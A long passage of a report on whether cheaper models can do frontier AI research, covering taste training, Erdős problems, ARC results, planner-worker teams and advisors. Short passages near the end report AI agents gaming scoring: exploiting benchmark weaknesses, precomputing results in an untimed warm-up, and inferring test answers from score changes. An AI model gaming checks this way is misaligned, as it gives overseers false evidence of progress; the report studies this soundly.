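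### Learning from how decisions turned out

Pan and colleagues took the right answer from what happened rather than from anyone's preference. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on the 390 engineering questions in Taste-Bench, using a form of distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model:

1. The teacher reads a question along with a note that names the direction that succeeded and the one to avoid.
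2. It reasons about the question and picks an option. Because of the note, it picked the right one in 638 of the 639 answers that Pan and colleagues kept.
3. The student reads the question without the note and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the reasoning and for the final choice.
4. The student then answers the same training questions with its own reasoning, and a short second round of training corrects its final choices.

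Pan and colleagues expected that a model trained only on the right answers would memorise them, because each question has only one correct letter to learn from. The teacher's reasoning gives the student an example of how to get from the evidence to the choice.

They divided the questions into two halves, or folds, that shared no tasks or agent runs. They trained one student on each fold and tested it on the other, again counting a question as correct only if the student chose the right answer with the options in both orders.

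| Model | Engineering questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.0 |
| Qwen after training | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen before training | 30.0 |

The student closed about two-thirds of the gap to Sol after roughly two hours of training per fold on a single chip. Training corrected 104 of its wrong answers and introduced 34 new errors.

The teacher in the experiment was the same 27-billion-parameter model as the student, and its only advantage was that it had been given the answer. The student was therefore not copying a frontier model's judgment, and the result shows that a fairly small model can learn judgment from outcomes. Frontier models produced the runs and wrote the questions, but the outcomes of the runs determined which direction was right.

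Some of the improvement was memorisation. With each order of the options counted separately, the students' accuracy rose from 48.6 to 92.9 percent on the questions they had trained on, but only from 42.7 to 62.4 percent on the others. Both folds also drew on the same 11 software projects, so a student may have learned patterns specific to those projects. Pan and colleagues did not train on the 112 research questions or report the student's results on them, so the evidence that this training improves judgment about AI research is indirect.

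The next experiment tested whether better judgment helped an agent finish its work. The agent, the untrained Qwen model, worked on 41 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. Before each task, it received notes on the decisions where earlier runs had diverged, 98 in all. Each note described the situation and recommended one of the two directions.

| Advice | Tasks completed (%) |
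|---|---|
| None | 14.6 |
| Chosen by the student | 33.7 |
| Always correct | 39.0 |

The student recommended the right direction at 77 of the 98 decisions, and its advice produced most of the gain that perfect advice did. Pan and colleagues report a significance test only for the perfect advice, which clearly helped. They also don't explain the 33.7 percent figure, which isn't a whole number of tasks out of 41 and may be an average over several runs.

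The notes gave the agent more than the student's judgment. They came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so they showed the agent which decisions it was likely to face. They also included instructions to run tests and see them pass before submitting, which could have raised the agent's success rate even if the recommendations were useless. The experiment didn't include a version in which the untrained model chose the recommendations, so there's no way to tell how much of the 19-point gain came from training.

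A new research problem would have no earlier runs from which to write the notes, so the agent would have to notice for itself when it had reached an important decision. A developer that did have earlier runs with known results could often tell the agent which direction had worked instead of having a student guess.

### Predicting which papers get cited

Published papers provide far more outcomes to train on than agent runs do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They matched papers on the preprint site arXiv by subfield and date, and kept pairs in which the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30 percent of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 training pairs. The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and picks one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for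 correct picks.

The test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps in citations. The scoring was the same as on Taste-Bench, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model (parameters) | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5 | 81.5 |
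| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 81.6 | – |

The smallest model's huge gain is misleading because its starting score of 5.3 percent was far below chance. This means it was choosing almost entirely by position, and much of what it learned was to stop doing so. The Qwen3 results are more informative because those models started well above chance. The larger one did better after training, but its lead shrank from 11.6 points to 5.4. The larger model slightly outscored GPT-5.4, which had no such training, although GPT-5.4 led by 87.5 to 83.5 percent on computer science papers.

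Whether this is research taste depends on how much a paper's reception reveals about the idea behind it. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers give such a verdict when they build on some papers and ignore others. The skill also carried over to other measures of quality. Without further training, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 76.8 to 88.5 percent at predicting which of two papers reviewers for the AI conference ICLR had rated higher. These comparisons were fairly easy because the pairs came from the best- and worst-rated tenths of submissions. Both Qwen3 models also gained 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers by the same researcher and on pairs about very similar topics, so famous authors and fashionable subjects can't explain the whole improvement.

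But an abstract describes finished work, usually with its best results. A researcher choosing between two experiments doesn't know the results yet, and the bad ideas that would most test her judgment rarely become papers. Papers on subjects that many people work on also tend to get more citations. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model correctly preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That kind of judgment could help a developer choose a field, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to abandon a training run after six hours.

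Tong and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter citation predictor to reward models during training to propose ideas. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, according to a vote of three stronger models. When the rewards came from the 4-billion-parameter model before it was trained to predict citations, the win rate was 73.0 percent, so most of the advantage did not depend on that training. The three models were asked to judge which idea would get more citations, and nobody tried the ideas out.

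### Imitation, outcomes and practice

Based on these experiments, a developer has three ways to teach a cheaper model judgment. They can have the model imitate a teacher's choices or ratings, train it on decisions whose outcomes are known, or let it do research and reward it for the result. Reinforcement learning can be used for all three. Gong and colleagues used it to reward similarity to human decisions, and Tong and colleagues used it to reward correct predictions about citations. Whether a method uses reinforcement learning matters less than whether the reward depends on a teacher's opinion or on the actual outcome.

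| Source of judgment | What the model learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A teacher's choices, reasoning or ratings | It copies the teacher's mistakes |
| Recorded outcomes | Past decisions where one direction did better | It covers only directions that someone has tried |
| Practice | The results of its own research | Every attempt uses experiment compute |

Imitation is the easiest of the three to scale, because the teacher can rate as many ideas as the developer can afford. It makes the most sense when the teacher's judgment is much better than the student's. Even the best models did badly on the Taste-Bench questions whose answers depended on work no one had done yet, so a student that copied them perfectly would do no better.

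Experimental outcomes can correct the judgment of a teacher model as well as a student, but clean outcomes are hard to find. Pan and colleagues had to discard about eight in nine of their candidate decisions. A developer that runs thousands of agents a day would have a much larger supply. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which studies whether records of past experiments can reduce the need for new runs, warns that better prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives of experiments. Most of those organisations already have frontier models.

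Through practice, a model can learn from the situations it gets into itself and discover directions that no earlier agent tried. The main obstacle is computing time. If each attempt used the 40 hours of chip time that Jaffe and Sherburn allow on a TasteVal task, 1,000 attempts would take 40,000 chip-hours. It is also hard to tell from an attempt's final score which of its many decisions was responsible. Pan and colleagues' method of comparing two runs that diverge at a known point gives a clearer signal, and they could reuse existing runs.

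The methods can also be combined. A developer could tell its frontier model how a decision turned out, have it explain why one direction was better, and train the cheaper model on the explanation. Pan and colleagues did this with a teacher no stronger than the student. Repeating their experiment with a frontier teacher would show whether its explanations teach the student anything beyond the outcome, and so whether distillation from the frontier model adds to what a cheaper model can learn on its own.

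Training of this kind may not close the gap in taste between cheaper and frontier models, because a developer can train both on the same records. Tong and colleagues' results suggest the gap would narrow but remain, at least for models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their experiment can't show how much a frontier model would gain from the same 390 questions.

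## Solving new problems

A research agent can design a good experiment and run it correctly using only methods that other people invented. Finding a new method is much rarer, and a cheaper model could lose that ability before it loses everyday skills.

### Rare successes and small differences in ability

Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, and an attempt succeeds if its quality passes a threshold. The table compares a frontier model with a cheaper one whose average attempt is about 1.2 standard deviations worse.

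| Frontier model's success rate | Cheaper model's success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 11% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 16 |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 50 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the ratio of success rates grows as the problem gets harder. Real attempts may not follow a bell curve, and if unusually good attempts are more common than the curve implies, the ratio grows more slowly.

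Suppose the cheaper model costs a tenth as much per attempt. On the easiest problem it needs 1.7 times as many attempts, so each success costs about a sixth as much as with the frontier model. On the hardest, the frontier model needs 100 attempts on average and the cheaper one needs 5,000, so each success costs five times as much with the cheaper model. With a budget for 100 frontier attempts on that problem, a developer has a 63 percent chance of at least one success using the frontier model and an 18 percent chance using the cheaper one. The cheaper model would have to cost less than a fiftieth as much per attempt to have the lower cost per success there.

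This assumes that the developer can recognise a success without extra work. Suppose that an automatic check wrongly accepts 1 in 100 failed attempts. The frontier model's 100 attempts would produce about one real solution and one false one. The cheaper model's 5,000 would produce one real solution and about 50 false ones, and someone would have to sort through them. Repeated attempts with a cheaper model therefore help most where a computer can check the answer reliably.

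Extra attempts help only if they differ. On-policy distillation can narrow a student to one good approach, so a thousand of its attempts could contain few distinct ideas. This is a guess based on how the method works, because the main tests on unsolved problems compare separate models rather than a teacher with its student.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

Mathematics suits repeated attempts because the program Lean can check proofs written in its language. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, started from 652 that were still open in August 2026 and chose only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

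Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A score of two against zero could easily be luck, but Epoch AI reran Astra on the problems with larger budgets and varying software around the model. Astra solved the same two problems in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models had failed both, so Astra's advantage on these problems is probably real.

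None of the five comes from a developer's cheapest line. Sol does cost about half as much per token as Astra, so its $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens, but it solved neither problem.

The extra attempts also show how unevenly success is spread across problems.

| Problems | Astra's successes |
|---|---|
| 74 and 126 | 10 of 10 attempts |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts |
| 548 and 571 | 2 of 6 attempts |
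| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 attempts |

Reaching five solutions cost more than $220,000 in compute, compared with about $20,000 for the original run that found two. If Astra had a 1 in 100 chance per attempt of solving each of the 56 unsolved problems, it would fail 172 times in a row about 18 percent of the time. The experiment therefore can't distinguish problems that are very hard for Astra from those it would never solve.

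A model also has to translate its proof into Lean, so some of the zeros may come from models that had a correct argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A cheaper model that had the right idea could run out of money during the translation.

People and AI systems had nonetheless solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

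Older models can also solve some problems once a newer one has shown that a solution exists. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open mathematics problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that two older models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question. But knowing that a problem has a solution within reach is a large hint, and nobody measured how many problems Sol and Fable would have failed to solve.

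### Cheaper models on unfamiliar puzzles

ARC Prize, which tests models on puzzles they haven't seen before, includes cheaper models. In its first two tests, a model sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (entry for the whole family) | 97.5 | 92.5 |
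| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.5 | 84.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 30 version) | 90.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 31 version) | 89.0 | 61.4 |

Luna trails its family's best result by about 7 points on the easier test and 33 on the harder one. Gemini 3.7 Flash loses much less, so a low price doesn't always mean a large drop on harder puzzles. These puzzles have definite answers, and solving one takes far less time than finding a new training method.

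ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in an unfamiliar interactive environment and measures how few actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a measure of how much experience the model requires. Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent and GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent, although their scores on the earlier tests were nearly equal.

Part of such a gap can come from the software around the model. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Comparing a cheap model with an expensive one on this test therefore requires identical settings, since a difference in scores may otherwise come from the settings.

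### New ideas in AI research tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the submissions to TasteVal, their benchmark of research taste. They sorted the submissions into four classes, and the table includes their human experts' results.

| Label | Meaning | Human submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20 |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way not found in the literature | 72 |
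| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one component | 8 |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that is new | 0 |

They had Claude Fable 5, with web access to search for earlier work, label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It classed none as Invented. It also found no Invented experiment among about 1,600 from the best tenth of runs, including failed and rejected proposals.

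The models invented nothing, but neither did the human experts, so this doesn't show that the models were less creative than people. Forty hours of chip time may be too short for an invention, or the tasks may not need one. Jaffe and Sherburn did find differences at the lower levels. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from runs above 0.5 were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 1 in 30 of any model's submissions were Modified. On these tasks, a cheaper model that can only adjust settings falls behind even when no new idea is needed.

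Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, reached a similar result in *Beyond Final Scores*. They tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as improving a model or making a program run faster on graphics chips. In each task, an agent starts from a working but poor solution and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Each model tried every task three times, and the researchers checked how novel the best of the three solutions was.

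Only 3 of the 252 solutions contained a new approach, and 44 percent added several known techniques to a standard method. The three new approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0. None came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models with the best top scores. This is weak evidence that cheaper models are more inventive, because if all seven models were equally likely to produce a new approach, there would be about a 36 percent chance that none of the three came from Opus or GPT-5.5.

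All three solutions used familiar components in an unfamiliar way. Kimi, for instance, had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the pixels accordingly and corrected the remaining errors.

Repeated attempts roughly halved the gap between the best and worst of the seven models. The gap was 0.237 on average scores, which run from 0 to 1, but 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only each model's best attempt at each task. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at $89.90 per attempt, while LongCat cost $3.90 per attempt. Even the weakest model's best-of-three score was about 0.67, so three LongCat attempts got fairly close to one Opus attempt for about $12. These costs ignore the discounts that developers give for repeated input, which could change the cost ratio.

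Persistence within a run also matters. *AutoLab* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the tasks, tested 17 models and found that success depended mainly on continuing to measure, edit and respond to results, and less on the quality of the first attempt. Many rounds of this are affordable with a cheap model, provided it doesn't stop early.

But 16 of the 252 solutions exploited a weakness in the scoring, more than five times the number that contained a new approach. GPT-5.5 produced half of the 16. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation. It computed the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the calculation any faster. A developer who runs a cheap model thousands of times and keeps the highest score will tend to select tricks like this one.

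### A research question without a score

Many research questions have no program to score the answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An author of each paper graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would.

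Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus chip time for experiments. It read the literature, fixed problems with the rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without help on the engineering. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and didn't come up with good replacements. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. In the other, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the idea didn't work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

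AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Because of false positives like these, a developer that ran a cheap model thousands of times and kept whatever the most lenient reviewer accepted would collect many bad papers.

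Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, although Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days. They did not test a cheaper model, and because the frontier models failed so clearly, the test could hardly have shown how much worse a cheaper one was. Two papers are also a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team discloses this and has published the reviews so that others can check them.

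### How much novelty AI research needs

Much of current AI research seems to need little invention. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts on TasteVal, where no model invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress on their benchmark to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They warn that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas.

Benchmarks probably understate the need for novelty, though, because their designers favour tasks with a clear score that an agent can finish in hours or days. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures.

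Much of a field's progress can also depend on the small share of work that needs invention. Researchers had to invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, only once, and developers have since spent years tuning it and combining it with other methods. A cheaper model could do most of that later work and still be a poor choice for finding the next such design.

The cheaper model would also save less on that search than its token price suggests, because experiments cost the same whichever model proposes them. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which up to $100 was chip time. If every model involved cost a tenth as much, the run could still cost about $118. A developer could then afford about 2.4 times as many attempts, which isn't enough on a problem where the cheaper model needs 50 times as many.

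## Frontier planners directing cheaper workers

Cheaper models fall further behind the frontier model when choosing experiments and inventing methods than when carrying out well-defined tasks, so a developer could give the two kinds of work to different models. A planner, usually the frontier model, decides what to do, and workers, which can be cheaper models, do most of the work. The saving depends on how much the planner has to direct the workers and check their results.

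### Steps and handoffs

Most designs follow the same steps:

1. The planner reads the goal and splits it into subtasks.
2. It writes a brief for each subtask, which sets out the result it needs and the limits of the job.
3. The workers carry out their briefs, often at the same time. Each has its own context, the text that a model can take into account at once.
4. Each worker returns its result, usually with a short report.
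5. The planner checks and combines the results, then either finishes or plans another round.

Mistakes can enter at every step, including when a planner splits the work into subtasks that depend on the same decision. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes how the coding company Cursor had hundreds of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. In an early version of the system, planners that were unaware of each other built the same thing in different ways, and one run produced 54 software packages, three of them for the same query language. In the new version, planners have to settle design questions themselves before delegating, and the same model produced nine packages.

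A planner's brief can be too vague. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a planner told its workers to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, and two others duplicated each other's searches on current supply chains. Human experts also write vague briefs. In TasteVal, where a researcher describes experiments for a separate coder to run, a monitor rejected 5.6 of the 49 experiments that the average human expert proposed. Jaffe and Sherburn found that three-quarters of those rejections were for omitting details the coder needed. Opus 5.5 averaged about one rejection every two runs.

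Workers can also damage each other's work. When two of Cursor's workers changed the same file, each tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. The early version produced more than 70,000 such conflicts in under two hours. Cursor now has a separate agent resolve them, and a four-hour run has fewer than a thousand.

A worker's report is usually much shorter than the work behind it. In *Delegent* (2026), a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code, the planner receives only the worker's final report, not its tool output. This saves expensive tokens, but the planner can't notice a mistake that the worker left out of the report. A planner can also act too early. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that planners that kept working while their workers ran often used partial results or ended the task before the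 workers had finished. This lowered their benchmark score by about 6 points until the researchers told the planner to collect every report first.

If the planner misses a mistake in its check, the next round of briefs builds on it. Agents on long tasks already have trouble with their own earlier errors, and here one error can reach every worker at once.

### The cost of delegating

Suppose the frontier model would use a certain number of tokens to do a whole task alone, and call that cost 1. In a team, the planner keeps a share *f* of the tokens at the full price. Workers handle the rest at 1/*k* of the price. Checking their work costs *v*, measured as a fraction of the frontier model's cost for the whole task. The team's relative cost is

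*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k* + *v*

If the planner keeps a tenth of the tokens, workers cost a tenth as much per token, and checking costs 0.05, the total is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.24, which saves the developer about three-quarters of the cost. The table shows how the saving shrinks as checking becomes more expensive.

| Cost of checking (*v*) | Relative cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 76% |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | 61% |
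| 0.40 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 0.81 | 1.00 | None |

The saving disappears when *v* reaches (1 − *f*)(1 − 1/*k*). Making the workers cheaper still helps little, because the cost can never fall below *f* + *v*. Free workers would lower the cost only from 0.24 to 0.15.

The checking cost *v* includes repairs. If the planner has to redo a fifth of the workers' share, *v* rises by 0.18 and the total rises from 0.24 to 0.42. A weak worker can therefore cost more than a stronger one with a higher price per token.

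The formula also assumes that a team uses as many tokens as one agent, but teams usually use more. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used about 3.75 times as many as an agent. If the workers in the example used 3.75 times as many tokens, the relative cost would rise from 0.24 to 0.49.

In AI research, a worker's mistakes also waste chip time. The developer in the opening section uses 20 percent of its chips to run researchers and 80 percent for experiments. If distilled workers need 0.24 times as much compute as the frontier model, running them takes only 4.8 percent of the chips and leaves 95.2 percent for experiments. But if bugs in their code waste more than about 16 percent of that experiment compute, beyond what the frontier model would have wasted, the developer has less useful experiment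 compute than before.

### Teams that search for information

Anthropic's 2025 system is an early example of a team that mixes model tiers. It answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents, and does not run experiments. A lead agent saves a plan, starts several workers with separate search tasks, reads their findings, and decides whether to start more workers. A final agent adds the citations.

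A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test. It did best on questions that split into independent searches, such as finding every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500.

Anthropic gave no result for an all-Opus team, so this doesn't show that Sonnet workers were as good as Opus workers. Most of the gain may have come from using more tokens, which explained 80 percent of the variation in performance in a separate analysis of a web-browsing benchmark. Anthropic also warned that most coding work suited teams poorly at the time, because it has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel and models were not yet good at coordinating.

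### Cheap workers that write code

Cursor's SQLite project tested cheap workers on a large piece of code. The swarm received the 835-page manual but not the original program, its tests or internet access. Lin scored the new database by the share of queries in a hidden test suite that it answered correctly. Every mix of models scored between 73 and 85 percent after four hours and eventually reached 100 percent. The costs differed much more than the scores, though two of the cost figures come from the news site The Decoder.

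| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Nearly all of the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus as planner. The planners cost about $1,200 and $930, respectively.

Fable 5 was the better planner, but its run cost about two-thirds more than the run planned by Opus 4.8. Fable costs about twice as much per token but used so few tokens that its planning cost slightly less than Opus's. The extra expense came from its workers, which used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus. A run with Grok 4.5 in both roles was also cheaper than the Fable run. A developer therefore can't choose a planner by its price or benchmark scores alone, because a terse plan can leave the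 workers with more to figure out.

Cursor makes Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in the result. It ran Opus 4.8 on its own, without Composer, but graded that run only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about its quality. The results therefore don't show how much quality, if any, is lost by using cheaper workers. Cursor also trained Composer to match a copy of itself that was given hints, so Composer's success is little evidence of what a student can learn from a frontier model.

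Samway and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, ran a more controlled test with less encouraging results. In their main benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent gets documentation and a working program that it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves the same way. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and either Sol or the much cheaper Luna as workers on 200 tasks, and controlled which stage of the work the lead handed over.

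Teams made up only of Sol beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Workers were most useful before coding began, when they ran the original program in parallel to find out how it behaved. A Sol lead that delegated only this exploration did as well as one that delegated at every stage and cost half as much.

The results with Luna workers depended on the stage:

| What Luna workers did | Result compared with Sol working alone |
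|---|---|
| Explored and planned | Higher score; 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost |
| Wrote the code | Lower score at a higher cost |
| Tested the code | About the same score |

Cheap explorers gave more than three times as much improvement per extra dollar as Sol workers. Results kept improving as teams added explorers, but adding more than four coders or testers helped little. A 17-agent team of mixed models scored within 1.4 points of a five-agent team of strong models and cost 70 percent less.

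On this evidence, the frontier model should write the code and cheap workers should gather information for it, which is nearly the reverse of how Cursor divided the work. The tasks may explain the difference, because Cursor's planner could take each brief from a detailed manual, while a ProgramBench agent first has to discover what the program does. On a second benchmark, which supplies the layout of the code and its tests, Samway and colleagues found that delegating the coding helped most. That result is tentative, because the benchmark has only 16 tasks and the models solve nearly all of them. The baselines also differ, since Samway and colleagues compared their teams with one strong agent working alone, whereas Cursor's graded comparisons were between swarms.

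An AI research experiment could resemble either task. If the planner has specified the data, model and settings, a coder can follow the description much as Cursor's workers followed the manual. Finding out why a training run gives a strange result is more like probing an unfamiliar program, and the cheap workers might be most useful there for reading logs and searching old experiments.

Small jobs may not be worth delegating. In one trial in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a strong model gave a small coding task to a cheap model running on a local computer. The cheap model's code passed the tests, but the strong model's usage cost $0.1856, compared with $0.1293 when it did the task itself, because writing the brief and inspecting the result took more tokens than writing the code. In the formula, *f* + *v* was about 1.4, before counting the cheap model's cost. Delegation also took 126 seconds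 instead of 27. Doing the work directly was cheapest for the strong model in all five of the study's task categories.

A planner has no obvious way to predict which jobs are worth delegating. *Partial Routing* (2026) proposes measuring this beforehand by running the expensive and cheap models separately on sample tasks, sorting their work into recurring subtasks, and comparing quality and cost on each. The results become instructions to the planner about what to delegate, with a setting that controls how much quality to risk. A developer with thousands of research runs a day would have plenty of data for this.

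### Advisors

In the designs above, the expensive model runs the whole project. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model runs the project and does the work, consulting Claude Opus 4.6 when it reaches a decision it can't handle. Opus reads the record so far and returns a plan, a correction or an instruction to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens. It never uses tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a multilingual coding benchmark with Opus as advisor than it did alone, and each task cost 11.9 percent less. The advised Sonnet used a special prompt with thinking turned off, while Sonnet alone had thinking turned on, so these settings may account for some of the difference. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more, rising from 19.7 to 41.2 percent on a benchmark of hard web searches. It still scored 29 percent below Sonnet but cost 85 percent less, so each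 correct answer cost about a fifth as much.

The cheaper model has to detect when it needs the frontier model's help. Small models often accept the first explanation they find, so they can miss problems they should refer to the frontier model. A developer could require consultation at fixed points, such as before every expensive training run, though that would raise the cost.

A small model can also advise a large one. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Asawa, Zhu and colleagues trained small open-weight models to write advice for models that only their owners can modify. The advisor reads the task and writes a suggestion, the larger model attempts the task with that suggestion, and reinforcement learning rewards the advisor according to the result. To save money, they paired the advisors with cheap models during training and with frontier models afterward.

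| Task | Frontier model | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating taxes from official instructions | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% correct | 85.6% correct |
| Fixing software problems | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 steps | 26.3 steps |
| Translating Kalamang, a language with little written text | GPT-5 | 46.2 points | 47.8 points |

The tax result is the largest, but it comes from only 25 test cases at the benchmark's easiest level. Gemini 3 Pro fixed as many problems as before in 17 percent fewer steps. The 24.6 percent in the paper's abstract is the saving for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

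The advisor needed training to be useful, and an untrained one could be worse than none. An untrained advisor lowered the tax score of the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini from 64.8 to 52.0 percent, while the trained one raised it to 76.8 percent. An untrained advisor that pushed Gemini 2.5 Flash to work faster reduced the share of software problems the model fixed from 61.2 to 52.6 percent.

The advisor also has to know something the larger model doesn't. The advice on Kalamang raised GPT-4o mini's translation score by almost 13 points but GPT-5's by less than 2, because GPT-5 already did nearly as well as a human expert. Advice gave no significant gain on standard mathematics problems. For AI research, the most promising source of extra knowledge would be the developer's private experiment records, which are similar to the outcomes from which Pan and colleagues' small model learned to judge engineering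 decisions.

But a frontier developer can train its own frontier model on those records. In a comparison on Kalamang, training a 7-billion-parameter model directly raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training a 3-billion-parameter advisor for it instead raised the score to 39.0, about 70 percent of the gain. An advisor makes more sense for people who can't modify the larger model, or for a developer that wants to update the advice often without retraining an expensive model.

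### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) is a detailed account of agents running an open research project by themselves. The agents' task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, where the weaker model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

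Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents did the research in parallel, each with its own workspace, and shared findings and code. The project had no planner and no cheaper workers. The small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, were the subjects of the experiments.

After 800 agent-hours over five days, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as working out correct test answers from changes in their score. One of their best methods made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it with a larger model on its production systems.

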